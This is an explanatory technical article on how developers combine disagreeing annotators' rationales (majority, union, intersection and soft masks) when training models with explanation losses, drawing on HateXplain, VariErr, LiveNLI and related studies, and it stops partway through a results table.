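# Combining human rationales that disagree when training and overseeing AI systems

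## Rationales and how they are used to train a model

Developers of machine-learning models pay people to label data, for example by marking a review as negative, a scan as showing a tumour, or one answer as better than another. Some developers also ask these annotators for rationales. A rationale is the set of reasons a person gives for a judgment, as highlighted parts of the input or as written text. A developer can train a model on rationales as well as on labels.

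Suppose three annotators all label the restaurant review "The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us all evening" as negative, but highlight different words as their reasons. The first highlights "soup" and "cold", the second "waiter", "ignored" and "us", and the third "cold" and "ignored". Training compares the model's output with a training target, which is the label, mask or text that the training loss trains the model to match, and these annotations give three candidate targets. The developer can pick one, merge them, or build a model that accommodates all three. Each of these choices is an aggregation rule, meaning a procedure that turns several annotators' rationales into something to train or test the model against, and it is often written as a single line in a data-loading script.

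That line can affect what the model learns. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) trained a network to classify five-by-five images. The network could check whether the four corner pixels had the same colour or whether the three pixels in the top middle all had different colours, and either rule classified every image correctly. Trained only on labels, the network consistently learned the corner rule, whatever its random starting point. When it was penalised for relying on the corners, it learned the other rule. The labels fit both rules, so the annotation determined which one it learned. The restaurant review is similar, because either the cold soup or the rude waiter is enough to make it negative.

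### The forms a rationale takes

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of human explanations for language tasks and sorts them into highlights, free text and structured explanations.

Highlights are the parts of the input that an annotator marked as evidence. They can be written as a mask, with 1 for each marked token (a word or piece of a word) and 0 for the rest. Free-text explanations can include facts that aren't in the input. In one dataset in the review, an annotator explains why a sentence about a race dog running on a track contradicts one about the dog running around his yard: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." A highlight couldn't express this fact because it appears in neither sentence. Structured explanations are also written in words, but they have to follow a format, such as a chain of facts or a list of reasoning steps leading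 to the answer.

For images, the equivalent of a highlight is an outlined region, either a rectangular box or a tighter outline that follows the object. The mask has one entry per pixel. Boxes are easy to draw but imprecise. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, got models to focus on the objects in photographs even though their boxes included some background.

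People who give feedback on language models supply another kind of reason. For example, they may prefer one of two answers and note that the other made up a statistic, or flag the step where a worked solution goes wrong and explain the mistake. These reasons are harder to turn into masks. A reason for a preference concerns two texts and is often about something one of them leaves out.

Most of the datasets in Wiegreffe and Marasović's tables have one explanation per item, which hides any disagreement between annotators. A few have more, with three per post in one hate speech dataset and fifteen per item in a set of 700 judgments about the relevance of web pages. Four of the highlight datasets were collected with several explanations per item but released with only one, so the rationales had been merged, or some discarded, before outside researchers saw the data.

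### The loss, and where the rule enters

Rationale supervision means training a model with an added loss that compares its own explanation with a human rationale. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, give the general form, which in words is:

total loss = prediction loss(model's output, label) + λ × explanation loss(model's explanation, R)

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second grows as the model's explanation moves away from the human rationale R, and λ sets the weight of this second term. At λ = 0 the rationales have no effect. Ross and colleagues mostly used λ = 1,000, which made their two terms similar in size, so that value means little outside their set-up.

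With several annotators, R = A(r₁, r₂, …, rₘ), where A is the aggregation rule and each r is one annotator's rationale. The rest of the formula can stay the same, which is probably why papers tend to describe the rule much more briefly than the loss.

For a mask, the model's explanation has to give a number for every token or pixel. It also has to be differentiable, because training adjusts the model by following gradients. One such explanation is saliency, the gradient of the model's output with respect to each part of the input. A large value at a pixel means that a small change there would shift the output. Grad-CAM, a common alternative for images, also uses gradients but gives a coarser heat map.

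Ross and colleagues tested saliency on handwritten digits. They put a grey square in a corner of each image, with a shade that revealed the digit in training but was random at test time. The network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. Penalising large gradients on the squares fixed this. Their mask uses 1 to mark what the model should ignore, the reverse of the usual convention, because gradients on relevant pixels can properly be small when an input is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

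Attention is the usual choice for text. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each token's representation is a weighted mixture of the others, with attention weights that add up to 1. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) uses BERT, an older and smaller transformer that starts every text with a special marker token and classifies the text from that token's representation. The training penalises the squared difference between the human mask and the marker's attention to each word, at one chosen layer and attention head.

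The restaurant review shows what the rule does to such a loss. The six words missing from this table get 0 in every row.

| | soup | cold | waiter | ignored | us |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Annotator 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Annotator 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority mask (more than half) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Union mask (at least one) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
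| Intersection mask (all) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft mask (share of annotators) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The same three people's rationales train the model differently depending on how they are combined. Since attention adds up to 1, the model best matches the majority mask by putting 0.5 on "cold" and 0.5 on "ignored". The best match for the union mask is 0.2 on each of five words, with "us" counting as much as "cold". The intersection mask is empty, and Eilertsen and colleagues switch the explanation term off for empty masks, so under that rule the model would learn nothing about reasons from the review. A soft mask, scaled to add up to 1, sets the targets at about 0.29 each for "cold" and "ignored" and 0.14 for each of the other three words.

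Training on written rationales uses the same two-part loss with a different second term. The model generates an explanation, and training raises the probability it gives to each successive token of the human explanation. *Explaining Question Answering Models through Text Generation* (2020) traces this standard method to several earlier papers. *Parallel Sentence-Level Explanation Generation for Real-World Low-Resource Scenarios* (2023) adds a loss of this kind to the label loss, with a separate weight for each. The rule for combining rationales must produce a text here, and it can't average three sentences as it could three masks.

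The rules for masks fall into four families. Voting rules keep the tokens that enough annotators marked. Reliability weighting, which researchers developed for medical images, estimates each annotator's sensitivity (the chance of marking what belongs in the mask) and specificity (the chance of leaving out what doesn't), and weights their marks accordingly. Annotator models learn to predict each person's marks separately, which delays or avoids merging them. Disagreement-preserving targets, such as the soft mask, retain the spread of annotators' opinions.

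### HateXplain and the measurement of agreement

Much of the evidence on these rules for text comes from *HateXplain* (Mathew and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, named the group it targeted, and highlighted the words that led them to that label. Only posts judged hateful or offensive have rationales, two or three each, because a normal post has nothing to highlight.

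The number of rationales changes the effect of the aggregation rule. Eilertsen and colleagues keep a token if at least 50% of the annotators who supplied a rationale marked it, which they call majority voting. This does require a majority when there are three rationales, but when there are two, a single mark reaches 50%, so the mask is the union of both. For the dataset's first models, their own baselines, Mathew and colleagues instead averaged the masks across annotators and passed the result through a softmax, a function that turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Those models therefore trained on a soft target, while some later work used a hard one.

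How much do the annotators disagree? Counting matches gives a flattering answer for masks, since most words in most posts are evidence of nothing and everyone leaves them at 0. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is defined as

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a case in which two people, Meg and Owen, each sort ten items into 0 and 1. They match on six, which sounds passable. But 14 of their 20 values are zeros, and two values drawn at random from that pool would differ 44.2% of the time. Meg and Owen differed 40% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.442, or 0.095, barely above chance.

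*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.42 for the labels in HateXplain (Mathew and colleagues reported 0.46) and 0.49 for the rationales. This means that annotators disagreed about labels 58% as often as chance would predict, and about highlights 51% as often. These figures don't show that people agree more on reasons than on labels, because the first is for choosing one of three classes for a whole post and the second is for marking words. In HateBRXplain, a similar Portuguese dataset of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, two experts agreed more on labels (0.75) than on rationales (0.62).

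In content analysis, where alpha comes from, researchers usually want at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions down to about 0.67. HateXplain falls well short. Some developers respond to low agreement by going back to the annotators. For *X-MuTeST* (2026), a multilingual hate speech dataset that also has three annotators per post, the developers held extra guidance sessions and had people mark the posts again, and agreement rose. Whether that is an improvement depends on why the annotators differed, and alpha doesn't distinguish annotators who were careless from those who read the post carefully and saw different things in it.

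### Measures for the trained model

Most papers in this area score a model's explanations with measures from the *ERASER* benchmark (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019). They cover plausibility, which is how closely an explanation matches human rationales, and faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what drove the output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and Dembinsky and colleagues found that training on rationales often improves the match with human rationales more than it improves the model's behaviour.

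Token F1 measures plausibility. If the model highlights "cold", "waiter" and "ignored" in the restaurant review, two of its three words are in the majority mask (precision 0.67), and those are the only words in that mask (recall 1). F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.8. It is 0.75 against the union mask and 0.4 against the first annotator's mask alone. The model's highlights are the same each time, so a plausibility score depends partly on the rule used to make the test masks.

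Intersection-over-union, or IoU, is the number of tokens in both highlights divided by the number in either. The model's three words score 0.67 against the majority mask and 0.25 against the first annotator. DeYoung and colleagues count a predicted span as a match when its IoU with a human span exceeds 0.5, and calculate an F1 score from the matches. Muscato and colleagues describe the same threshold, but the formula in their appendix is 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU), which equals token F1 for a single text. IoU-F1 figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable. For models that give each token a score instead of a yes or no, papers usually report AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the human-marked tokens rank above the rest.

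Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure faithfulness and don't require human rationales. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence falls when someone deletes the words it highlighted. If the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 on the full review and 0.3 without the three words it highlighted, comprehensiveness is 0.6, and higher is better. Sufficiency is how much confidence falls when only the highlighted words remain. If confidence is still 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05, and lower is better. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) reverses the sufficiency scale so that higher is better for both measures.

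Carton and colleagues also applied the two measures to human rationales from six datasets, and the rationales often scored poorly. In five of the six, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model they tried, than for much simpler classifiers. This is partly a problem with the measures. For example, if a model predicts "no personal attack" even for an empty text, an empty rationale looks perfectly sufficient. So these scores can't be used to decide which of three annotators had the right reasons, because they measure how a particular model responds to the rationales.

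The last measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares the model's label distribution p with the annotators' label distribution q. If two of three annotators call a post offensive and one calls it normal, q is (0.67, 0.33). Accuracy measures only whether the model picked the majority label. Jensen-Shannon divergence takes the midpoint of the two distributions, m = ½(p + q), and averages the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) of p from m and of q from m. Identical distributions score 0 and, with logarithms to base 2, distributions that don't overlap score 1. A model that gives "offensive" a probability of 1 and a model that outputs (0.6, 0.4) are both correct by accuracy, but the first has a divergence of 0.19 and the second about 0.003.

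## Why people give different reasons

Annotators' rationales can differ for at least four reasons. People make mistakes. They have different marking habits, so one person marks only the essential words and another includes more of the surrounding text. They can reach the same verdict through different but sound reasoning. And they can hold different values or read the task differently. Only mistakes are clearly noise that any developer would want to remove from the training target. But a mask contains only the words someone marked, so a rule that merges masks treats all four kinds of difference the same way.

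### The four causes

Many of the clearest examples come from natural language inference (NLI), in which people read a premise and a hypothesis and decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction), or neither (neutral). Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, had four annotators label 500 such pairs and write a sentence explaining each label they chose. One premise is about people who made little effort to convert locals in Asia to Christianity. An annotator labeled the pair as entailment and explained that the speaker doesn't understand, which has nothing to do with either text. All four annotators, including the one who wrote this explanation, rejected it when they reviewed it at least a month later.

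In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) collected at least ten explanations for each of the 122 items in their LiveNLI dataset. They found only six responses, on three items, that revealed a misreading. All six had labels that differed from everyone else's, so without the explanations they would have looked like minority opinions. Voting handles this kind of error well, as long as annotators rarely make the same mistake on the same item.

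Marking habits are harder to classify as right or wrong, partly because developers don't agree on what to ask for. Sen, Samory and colleagues note in *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations* that some tasks require annotators to mark every word that supports the decision, while others require just enough words to justify it. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) gave people 100 short biographies of medical workers. People marked eight words on average when asked why someone was, say, a surgeon, but four when asked why the person was a surgeon rather than a physician. The highlights for the two questions matched each other about as well as different annotators' highlights for a single question did, so people were mostly choosing fewer words from the same evidence for the second question.

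That experiment varied the question, but people who get a vague question have to decide for themselves how much to mark. Suppose one annotator marks eight words and another marks four of those eight. Their token F1 is 0.67 and their intersection-over-union is 0.5, even though they may agree completely about what the evidence is. An intersection mask then keeps only the four shared words, while a union mask keeps all eight. Developers can reduce the problem with clearer instructions, or by adjusting for how much each person usually marks, without deciding whose view is right.

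Annotators can also reach the same label through different sound arguments. In one LiveNLI example, the speaker in the premise is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." Two annotators chose contradiction. One assumed that both texts were about the same season, so "summer" was wrong. The other reasoned that someone who hates winter for its dead plants probably loves summer. Neither made a mistake, yet combining their masks could produce an argument that neither of them made. An intersection mask can lose both arguments, and a majority mask can keep half of each. A developer who wants usable reasons has to keep at least one argument whole. The choice of argument also matters, because arguments that lead to the same label in training can lead to different labels on new data, as the two rules for classifying images did in Ross and colleagues'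 experiment.

Finally, people can be answering different questions. Another LiveNLI hypothesis is that the commentator George Stephanopoulos has a very large following among pundits because of his stance on air strikes. Some annotators judged whether the following was large, and others judged whether his stance was the reason for it. Jiang and colleagues found differences of this kind in 28 of the 122 items. Developers can sometimes settle them by specifying which question to answer. Differences in values are harder to resolve. If one person consistently finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another consistently doesn't, better instructions can only tell one of them to apply the other's standard. Averaging their judgments gives the model a standard that neither of them holds. Whoever picks the training target is therefore deciding whose judgment counts, and should probably do so knowingly.

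### Agreement on labels and agreement on reasons

How common is it for people to agree on a label and disagree on the reason? *LiTEx* (2025) introduced a taxonomy of eight types of reasoning for NLI explanations. Six rely on the texts themselves, for example by noticing that two words mean the same thing or that the premise never mentions something. The other two rely on knowledge of the world. A trained annotator sorted the explanations for 1,002 items, each with three explanations of the same label. On a separate sample of 201 explanations, two people agreed closely about the types, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. (Kappa has the same scale as alpha but compares only two people.)

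In 61% of the *LiTEx* items, the explanations used more than one type of reasoning. The share was 78% for entailment and 48% for neutral, where most people just point out that something is missing. In LiveNLI, Jiang and colleagues found annotators choosing the same label for very different reasons in only 16 of 122 items (13%). Part of the gap comes from how finely each study sorts reasons, and part may come from how the explanations were collected. The people whose explanations *LiTEx* sorted were justifying a label that someone else had supplied, so the 61% reflects the variety of reasons people can find for a given answer, not the variety they would use unprompted. Even people who choose their own labels usually explain their choice afterwards, and Eberle and colleagues warn against treating a rationale as a record of how someone reached a decision.

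Hong, Chen and colleagues (*Agree, Disagree, Explain*, 2025) applied the same taxonomy to 1,404 explanations from LiveNLI and 1,933 from VariErr, two datasets in which annotators explained labels they had chosen themselves. For four annotators from each dataset, they checked how often two explanations of an item used the same type of reasoning.

| How the four labels split | Same type of reasoning, VariErr | Same type of reasoning, LiveNLI |
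|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Three against one | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Two against two | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Two, one and one | 0.50 | 0.54 |

People's labels only weakly predict their reasons, especially in LiveNLI. When all four people there chose the same label, 62% of pairs gave the same type of explanation, compared with 54% when the labels split three ways. Some of these matches happen by chance, because a few types account for most of the explanations.

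Hong and colleagues found that people who used the same type of reasoning tended to agree on the label, but people who agreed on the label were less likely to share a type of reasoning. This is partly a result of the taxonomy, because "the premise doesn't mention it" is nearly always an argument for the neutral label.

One item that appears in both datasets produced every combination of agreement and disagreement. The premise describes an author who began with hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and about what evidence would support or contradict them. The hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. Each cell of the table compares two of the eight annotators.

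| | Similar reasons | Different reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Same label** | Both chose neutral, because the text doesn't say whether the hunches were realistic. | Both chose contradiction. One argued that the author had evidence for the hunches, the other that nobody had called them unrealistic. |
| **Different labels** | One chose neutral because the text doesn't say whether the hunches were realistic. The other chose contradiction because it doesn't say they were unrealistic. | One chose neutral because the text doesn't say. The other chose contradiction because the author had evidence. |

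If the developer had collected only labels, the two cells in each row would look the same. Both cells in the top row would look unanimous, although in one of them an annotator chose contradiction because the text didn't state something, which is arguably a reason to choose neutral. In the bottom row, the annotators in the left-hand cell noticed the same gap in the text but disagreed about which label it called for, so defining the labels more precisely might bring them to agree. Those in the right-hand cell disagreed while relying on different considerations, so more precise definitions might not help.

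HateXplain seems to contain many posts that annotators labelled differently for similar reasons. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) looks at posts where annotators were split between "hateful" and "offensive". Pairs who chose different labels had an average intersection-over-union of 0.586 between their highlights, compared with 0.568 for pairs who chose the same label, a difference well within chance. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels. The paper attributes this to people having different thresholds for calling something hateful. This explanation fits the data better than carelessness does, although even someone who barely read a post might well highlight a slur in it.

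Highlights can also misrepresent whether annotators share a reason, a limit that written explanations don't have. In one *LiTEx* example, two annotators both highlight "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One explains that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that people don't wear tank tops in Alaska. Any aggregation rule would count these identical highlights as full agreement. In another example, the highlights differ but the explanations are much the same. Relying on highlights can therefore put an item in the wrong column of the table.

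### Whose reasons models match

Reasons may also vary between groups of people. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) recruited annotators from six groups, defined by whether they were Black, Latino or white and whether they were under 36 or over 37. After exclusions, 744 people remained, who each labelled about ten items and highlighted the words behind their choices. The items were 480 review sentences from DynaSent, 263 film review sentences from SST-2 and 500 common-sense questions from CoS-E. Every item had one annotator from each group.

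Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues compared rationales only on items where all six people had chosen the same label, so that disagreement about labels would not affect the comparison. This left 209 DynaSent reviews, 152 film reviews and 161 common-sense questions. Token F1 between pairs of groups was 0.60 to 0.67 for the DynaSent reviews, 0.52 to 0.64 for the film reviews and only 0.41 to 0.52 for the common-sense questions. For example, on a question about where you would find people standing in a line outside, people who agree on "bus depot" might mark "people standing", "a line outside" or both.

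Averaged over the datasets, young Black annotators matched the other groups least (0.54) and white annotators matched them most (0.58). This gap is small compared with how far all the groups' figures fall below 1. The design also makes it hard to tell how much of the disagreement is related to demographics. Each group supplied only one rationale per item, so nobody can check whether two young Black annotators would have matched each other any better.

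Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues then compared the groups' rationales with explanations from 16 transformer models trained only on labels, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa. For each group, they kept as many of a model's top-scoring words as that group typically marked. This adjusts for differences in how many words each group marks, but not for differences between individuals. On the two review datasets, the models' explanations were generally closer to those of older annotators, except that on the film reviews younger white annotators had a higher median score than older ones. Group differences were small for the common-sense questions. Across the 16 models, token F1 averaged 0.29, and the gap between a model's best-matched and worst-matched group averaged about 0.05.

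Larger models predicted labels better, but in most comparisons their explanations matched people's less well, and they were no fairer across groups. A model that predicted a group's labels well did not necessarily match that group's rationales. So a developer who tests only for equal accuracy could miss that a model's reasons look more sensible to some people than to others. A developer who scores plausibility against a majority mask could also miss this, because the score is a single number for everybody. However, a gap of 0.05 is modest, and these models are old and small by current standards.

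### Telling noise from a stable difference

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a way of separating the causes from survey research and psychology. They describe the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t as

Y = f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ)

Here μ is the shared interpretation of the item, δ is how this person's interpretation differs from it, β is the item's difficulty, ρ is the person's general tendencies, such as strictness, and σ is momentary noise from things like tiredness. Most mistakes belong in σ, marking habits resemble ρ, and differences in values or in how people read the task belong in δ. The formula has no term for different sound reasoning that leads to the same verdict, because it describes labels and the labels are the same.

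δ and σ are impossible to tell apart when each person annotates each item only once. Someone who sincerely finds a joke offensive produces the same data as someone who clicked the wrong button. If both annotate the joke again a few weeks later, only the sincere annotator should give the same answer.

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label the same 200 items twice, two weeks apart. The items covered offensive language, sentiment, natural language inference and whether words refer to something, and the researchers chose ones that earlier annotators had disagreed about. People disagreed with each other 33.3% of the time and with their own earlier answer 25.8% of the time. If everyone had the same leanings and answered with some randomness, the two rates would be equal. Stable differences between people may therefore account for only 7.5 percentage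 points of the disagreement on these hard items. This is a reason to doubt that every disagreement should be preserved as a perspective, and there are similar doubts about the preferences people state when they compare language models' answers.

How well people agree with their own earlier labels varies with expertise. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had people label techniques of social influence in texts before and after a long period of annotation. Experts had an average alpha of 0.51 with their earlier labels, and non-experts 0.39. In both groups, people agreed less with each other than with themselves. Some changed labels may reflect improvement rather than noise, because the annotators got practice between the two rounds.

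In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and name the function of each segment. The expert did this three times per myth, with at least five weeks between rounds. The boundaries fell in similar places each time (kappa of 0.47 to 0.73), but the names often changed (kappa of 0.17 to 0.29), even though the expert had designed the naming scheme. The study had only one reader and an unusual task, but if highlighting works in the same way, people might mark the same words twice and give a different reason the second time.

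Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to diagnose individual items. Disagreement between people who each gave the same answer when asked again would suggest that an item was subjective, while disagreement between people who also changed their own answers would suggest an ambiguous item or poor work. The idea is sensible, but it failed their test. Two researchers read the items and sorted them into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, and these categories didn't predict the agreement scores. The researchers also agreed poorly with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task.

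Consistency across items is another kind of evidence, and it doesn't require anyone to repeat their work. In Hong and colleagues' LiveNLI sample, one annotator relied on inferences from general world knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in 16%, on mostly the same items. Carelessness is unlikely to produce such a gap over more than a hundred items. It looks like personal style, which a model trained to reproduce one annotator's explanations could pick up.

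Adjudication, in which people review annotations afterwards, examines the reasons most directly. In VariErr's second round, the four annotators saw all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label. They accepted 89% of their own. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own explanation. By this standard, 188 of the 500 items contained at least one error. Removing the explanations that their own writers rejected raised alpha for the labels from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only those that at least two of the other three annotators accepted raised it to 0.69. Some items still had more than one valid label after either step, so only part of the disagreement was error.

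Self-review and peer review sometimes disagree. In one example, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because the text gives a price in cents. That annotator later rejected the explanation, but two of the other three accepted it. Peer review can also reject a sound reason because few people share it, so the rise to 0.69 isn't due entirely to removing errors. Self-review is the safer way to identify mistakes, although annotators who have just read everyone else's explanations may be persuaded by them rather than reminded of what they meant.

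Chew and colleagues fitted their model to these judgments and concluded that stable differences between annotators explain VariErr better than a single shared truth does. Their strongest result is that annotators differed greatly in how often they rejected their own explanations, while the item they were judging hardly mattered. When annotators judged each other's work, who was judging mattered far more than who had written it. Both results could mean that some people are stricter judges than others, not that they understand the texts differently. With four annotators, one unusually strict person could account for much of the effect.

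For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments in context, the developers went through the disagreements and sorted them by apparent source. Their categories include errors and disagreements that follow directly from an earlier disagreement. Rationales can differ in this second way, because annotators who disagree on the label will often give different reasons as a result. In HateXplain, for example, someone who calls a post normal highlights nothing.

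Few developers collect any of this evidence. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves, over half of them about machine translation. Fifteen of the 56 didn't give enough information to work out how long annotators waited before repeating the work. In most of the others, annotators repeated it in the same session, when they could still remember their answers. Nearly all of the repeat data is for labels rather than explanations. Sen and colleagues ask whether the same person would give the same explanation twice. VariErr answers only part of that question, because its annotators judged their old explanations but didn't write new ones.

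## Voting rules: majority, union and intersection

Developers who collect each annotation only once usually can't tell mistakes from real differences of opinion. A voting rule doesn't require them to, because it uses only the share of annotators who marked each token. If m annotators supply masks, the share for token j is

sⱼ = (r₁ⱼ + r₂ⱼ + … + rₘⱼ) ÷ m

where rᵢⱼ is 1 if annotator i marked the token and 0 otherwise. The union mask keeps tokens with a share above 0, the majority mask keeps those with a share above ½, and the intersection mask keeps those with a share of 1. Tsukamoto and Li (2026), in *Human Rationale Aggregation for Balancing Performance and Explainability in Text Classification*, illustrate the rules with three masks over six tokens:

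| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Annotator 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Annotator 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Intersection | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Union | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With three annotators, union, majority and intersection are the only voting thresholds that give different masks. With two, requiring more than half gives the intersection, whereas Eilertsen and colleagues' threshold of at least half gives the union.

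### Masks that match nobody's reasons

The intersection mask is empty when the annotators have no marked token in common, as in the restaurant review. Adding annotators makes this more likely, because each new person can only remove tokens from the intersection. The union can only grow as annotators are added, and it covers a whole post if even one of them highlights all of it.

Majority masks are less sensitive to any one person, but they can select a combination of tokens that no annotator marked. Suppose three annotators mark tokens {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. Each token has two votes out of three, so the majority mask is {1, 2, 3}, although each annotator marked only two tokens. The same problem occurs in referendums. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker (1996) showed in *The Paradox of Multiple Elections* that when people vote on several propositions separately, the winning combination can be the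 one that the fewest voters chose. In one set of votes in California, no voter was on the winning side of every proposition.

This matters more for rationales whose words depend on each other for their meaning. If a hotel review complains about noise, dirt and the price, and each annotator marks two of the complaints, a mask with all three is probably fine. But in the sentence "It was not funny or clever, just dull", the annotators might mark {not, funny}, {not, clever} and {dull}. Each is a sensible reason to call the review negative, but the majority mask contains only "not", which isn't a reason for any label. A model trained on many such masks might learn to treat negation itself as a sign of a bad review.

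The majority mask can also differ greatly in size from the annotators' masks. Nordström, Söderberg and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Image Segmentation With Noisy Labels* that if annotators mark less than half of an image on average, the majority mask can be anything from empty to twice their masks' average size. This is a problem for doctors estimating a tumour's volume and for developers who want short explanations.

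Brams and colleagues discuss letting people vote for whole combinations. For rationales, this would mean picking one annotator's complete mask, such as the one that overlaps most with the others. This guarantees that one person gave the whole set of reasons, but it discards everyone else's masks.

### How a loss works as a voting rule

A developer might try to avoid choosing a voting rule by keeping every annotator's mask and adding up the losses. *To Aggregate or Not?* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) calls the equivalent approach for labels "label separation". But the model still gives each token only one score, so the loss determines how the annotators' marks combine.

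Let p be the model's score for a token, between 0 and 1, and let s be the share of the m annotators who marked it. Since every mark is 0 or 1, the squared errors add up to

Σ(p − rᵢ)² = m(p − s)² + m·s(1 − s)

The second part doesn't depend on p, so it has no effect on training. The first part is m times the squared error against the average mask. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, gives the same result:

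−Σ[rᵢ log p + (1 − rᵢ) log(1 − p)] = −m[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

This is m times the cross-entropy against a target of s, and it is lowest at p = s. So for both losses, training on each person's mask separately is the same as training on the average mask, apart from a factor of m that the developer can absorb into λ.

Absolute error behaves differently:

Σ|p − rᵢ| = m[s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p] = m[s + (1 − 2s)p]

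This is a straight line in p. It slopes downwards if s is above ½, so the best score is 1, and upwards if s is below ½, so the best score is 0. Choosing the best score for each token therefore gives the majority mask. For example, if two of three annotators marked a token, a score of 0.67 gives a total absolute error of 1.33, while a score of 1 gives a total of 1. With squared error, 0.67 is the better score because its total is 0.67, compared with 1 for a score of 1.

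A developer who skips aggregation still chooses a voting rule through the loss, perhaps by accepting a library's default. Other losses correspond to other rules. If the loss penalises missing a marked token w times as heavily as scoring an unmarked one, the best score is 1 whenever s, the share of annotators who marked the token, exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + w). With three annotators, choosing the union mask therefore amounts to treating a missed mark as more than twice as bad as a spurious one (w above 2), and choosing the intersection mask amounts to treating it as less than half as bad (w below ½).

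These results assume that the model can score each token independently. Absolute error is a poor choice for attention weights, which must add up to 1, because it is lowest when all the attention is on the token that the most people marked. Training with squared error is still equivalent to training on the average mask, although the model may be unable to match that mask exactly.

Medical imaging researchers often use a loss based on the Dice coefficient, which equals token F1 when both masks contain only 0s and 1s. Nordström, Hult and Maki (2023), in *Marginal Thresholding in Noisy Image Segmentation*, explain that the mask with the best Dice score against the average mask keeps everything marked by a share of annotators greater than half that best score. Since Dice can't exceed 1, this threshold is never above ½, and it falls as annotators disagree more. In the restaurant review, the majority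 mask ("cold" and "ignored") has a Dice score of 0.615 against the average mask, and the union mask has 0.636. The threshold is half of 0.636, or 0.318, so the best mask includes every word that at least one of the three people marked. Switching from absolute error to Dice would therefore change the best mask for the same annotations from majority to union.

Developers can also choose the threshold after training. Nordström, Hult and Maki simulated annotators' drawing errors by distorting the outlines of three organs in medical scans. At a threshold of ½, models trained with cross-entropy had worse Dice scores than models trained with a Dice loss. When the researchers calculated a threshold for each image instead, the cross-entropy models did as well or better. This works only if the model's score for each pixel is close to the real share of annotators who would mark it. The simulation also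 assumed that all annotators were trying to draw the same true outline.

### Five rules on the same dataset

Tsukamoto and Li compared the rules by training BERT on *HateXplain*. They used the same majority-vote class labels throughout, so that only the rationales varied. They tested intersection, union, majority and average masks, as well as their own method, SampleOneAgg. In each of the five passes through the training data, SampleOneAgg randomly picks the intersection, union or majority mask for each post. The idea comes from machine translation, where some developers train on a different reference translation in each pass.

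| Rule | Accuracy | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.697 | 0.448 | 0.664 | 0.494 | 0.096 |
| Intersection | 0.685 | 0.531 | 0.820 | 0.554 | 0.051 |
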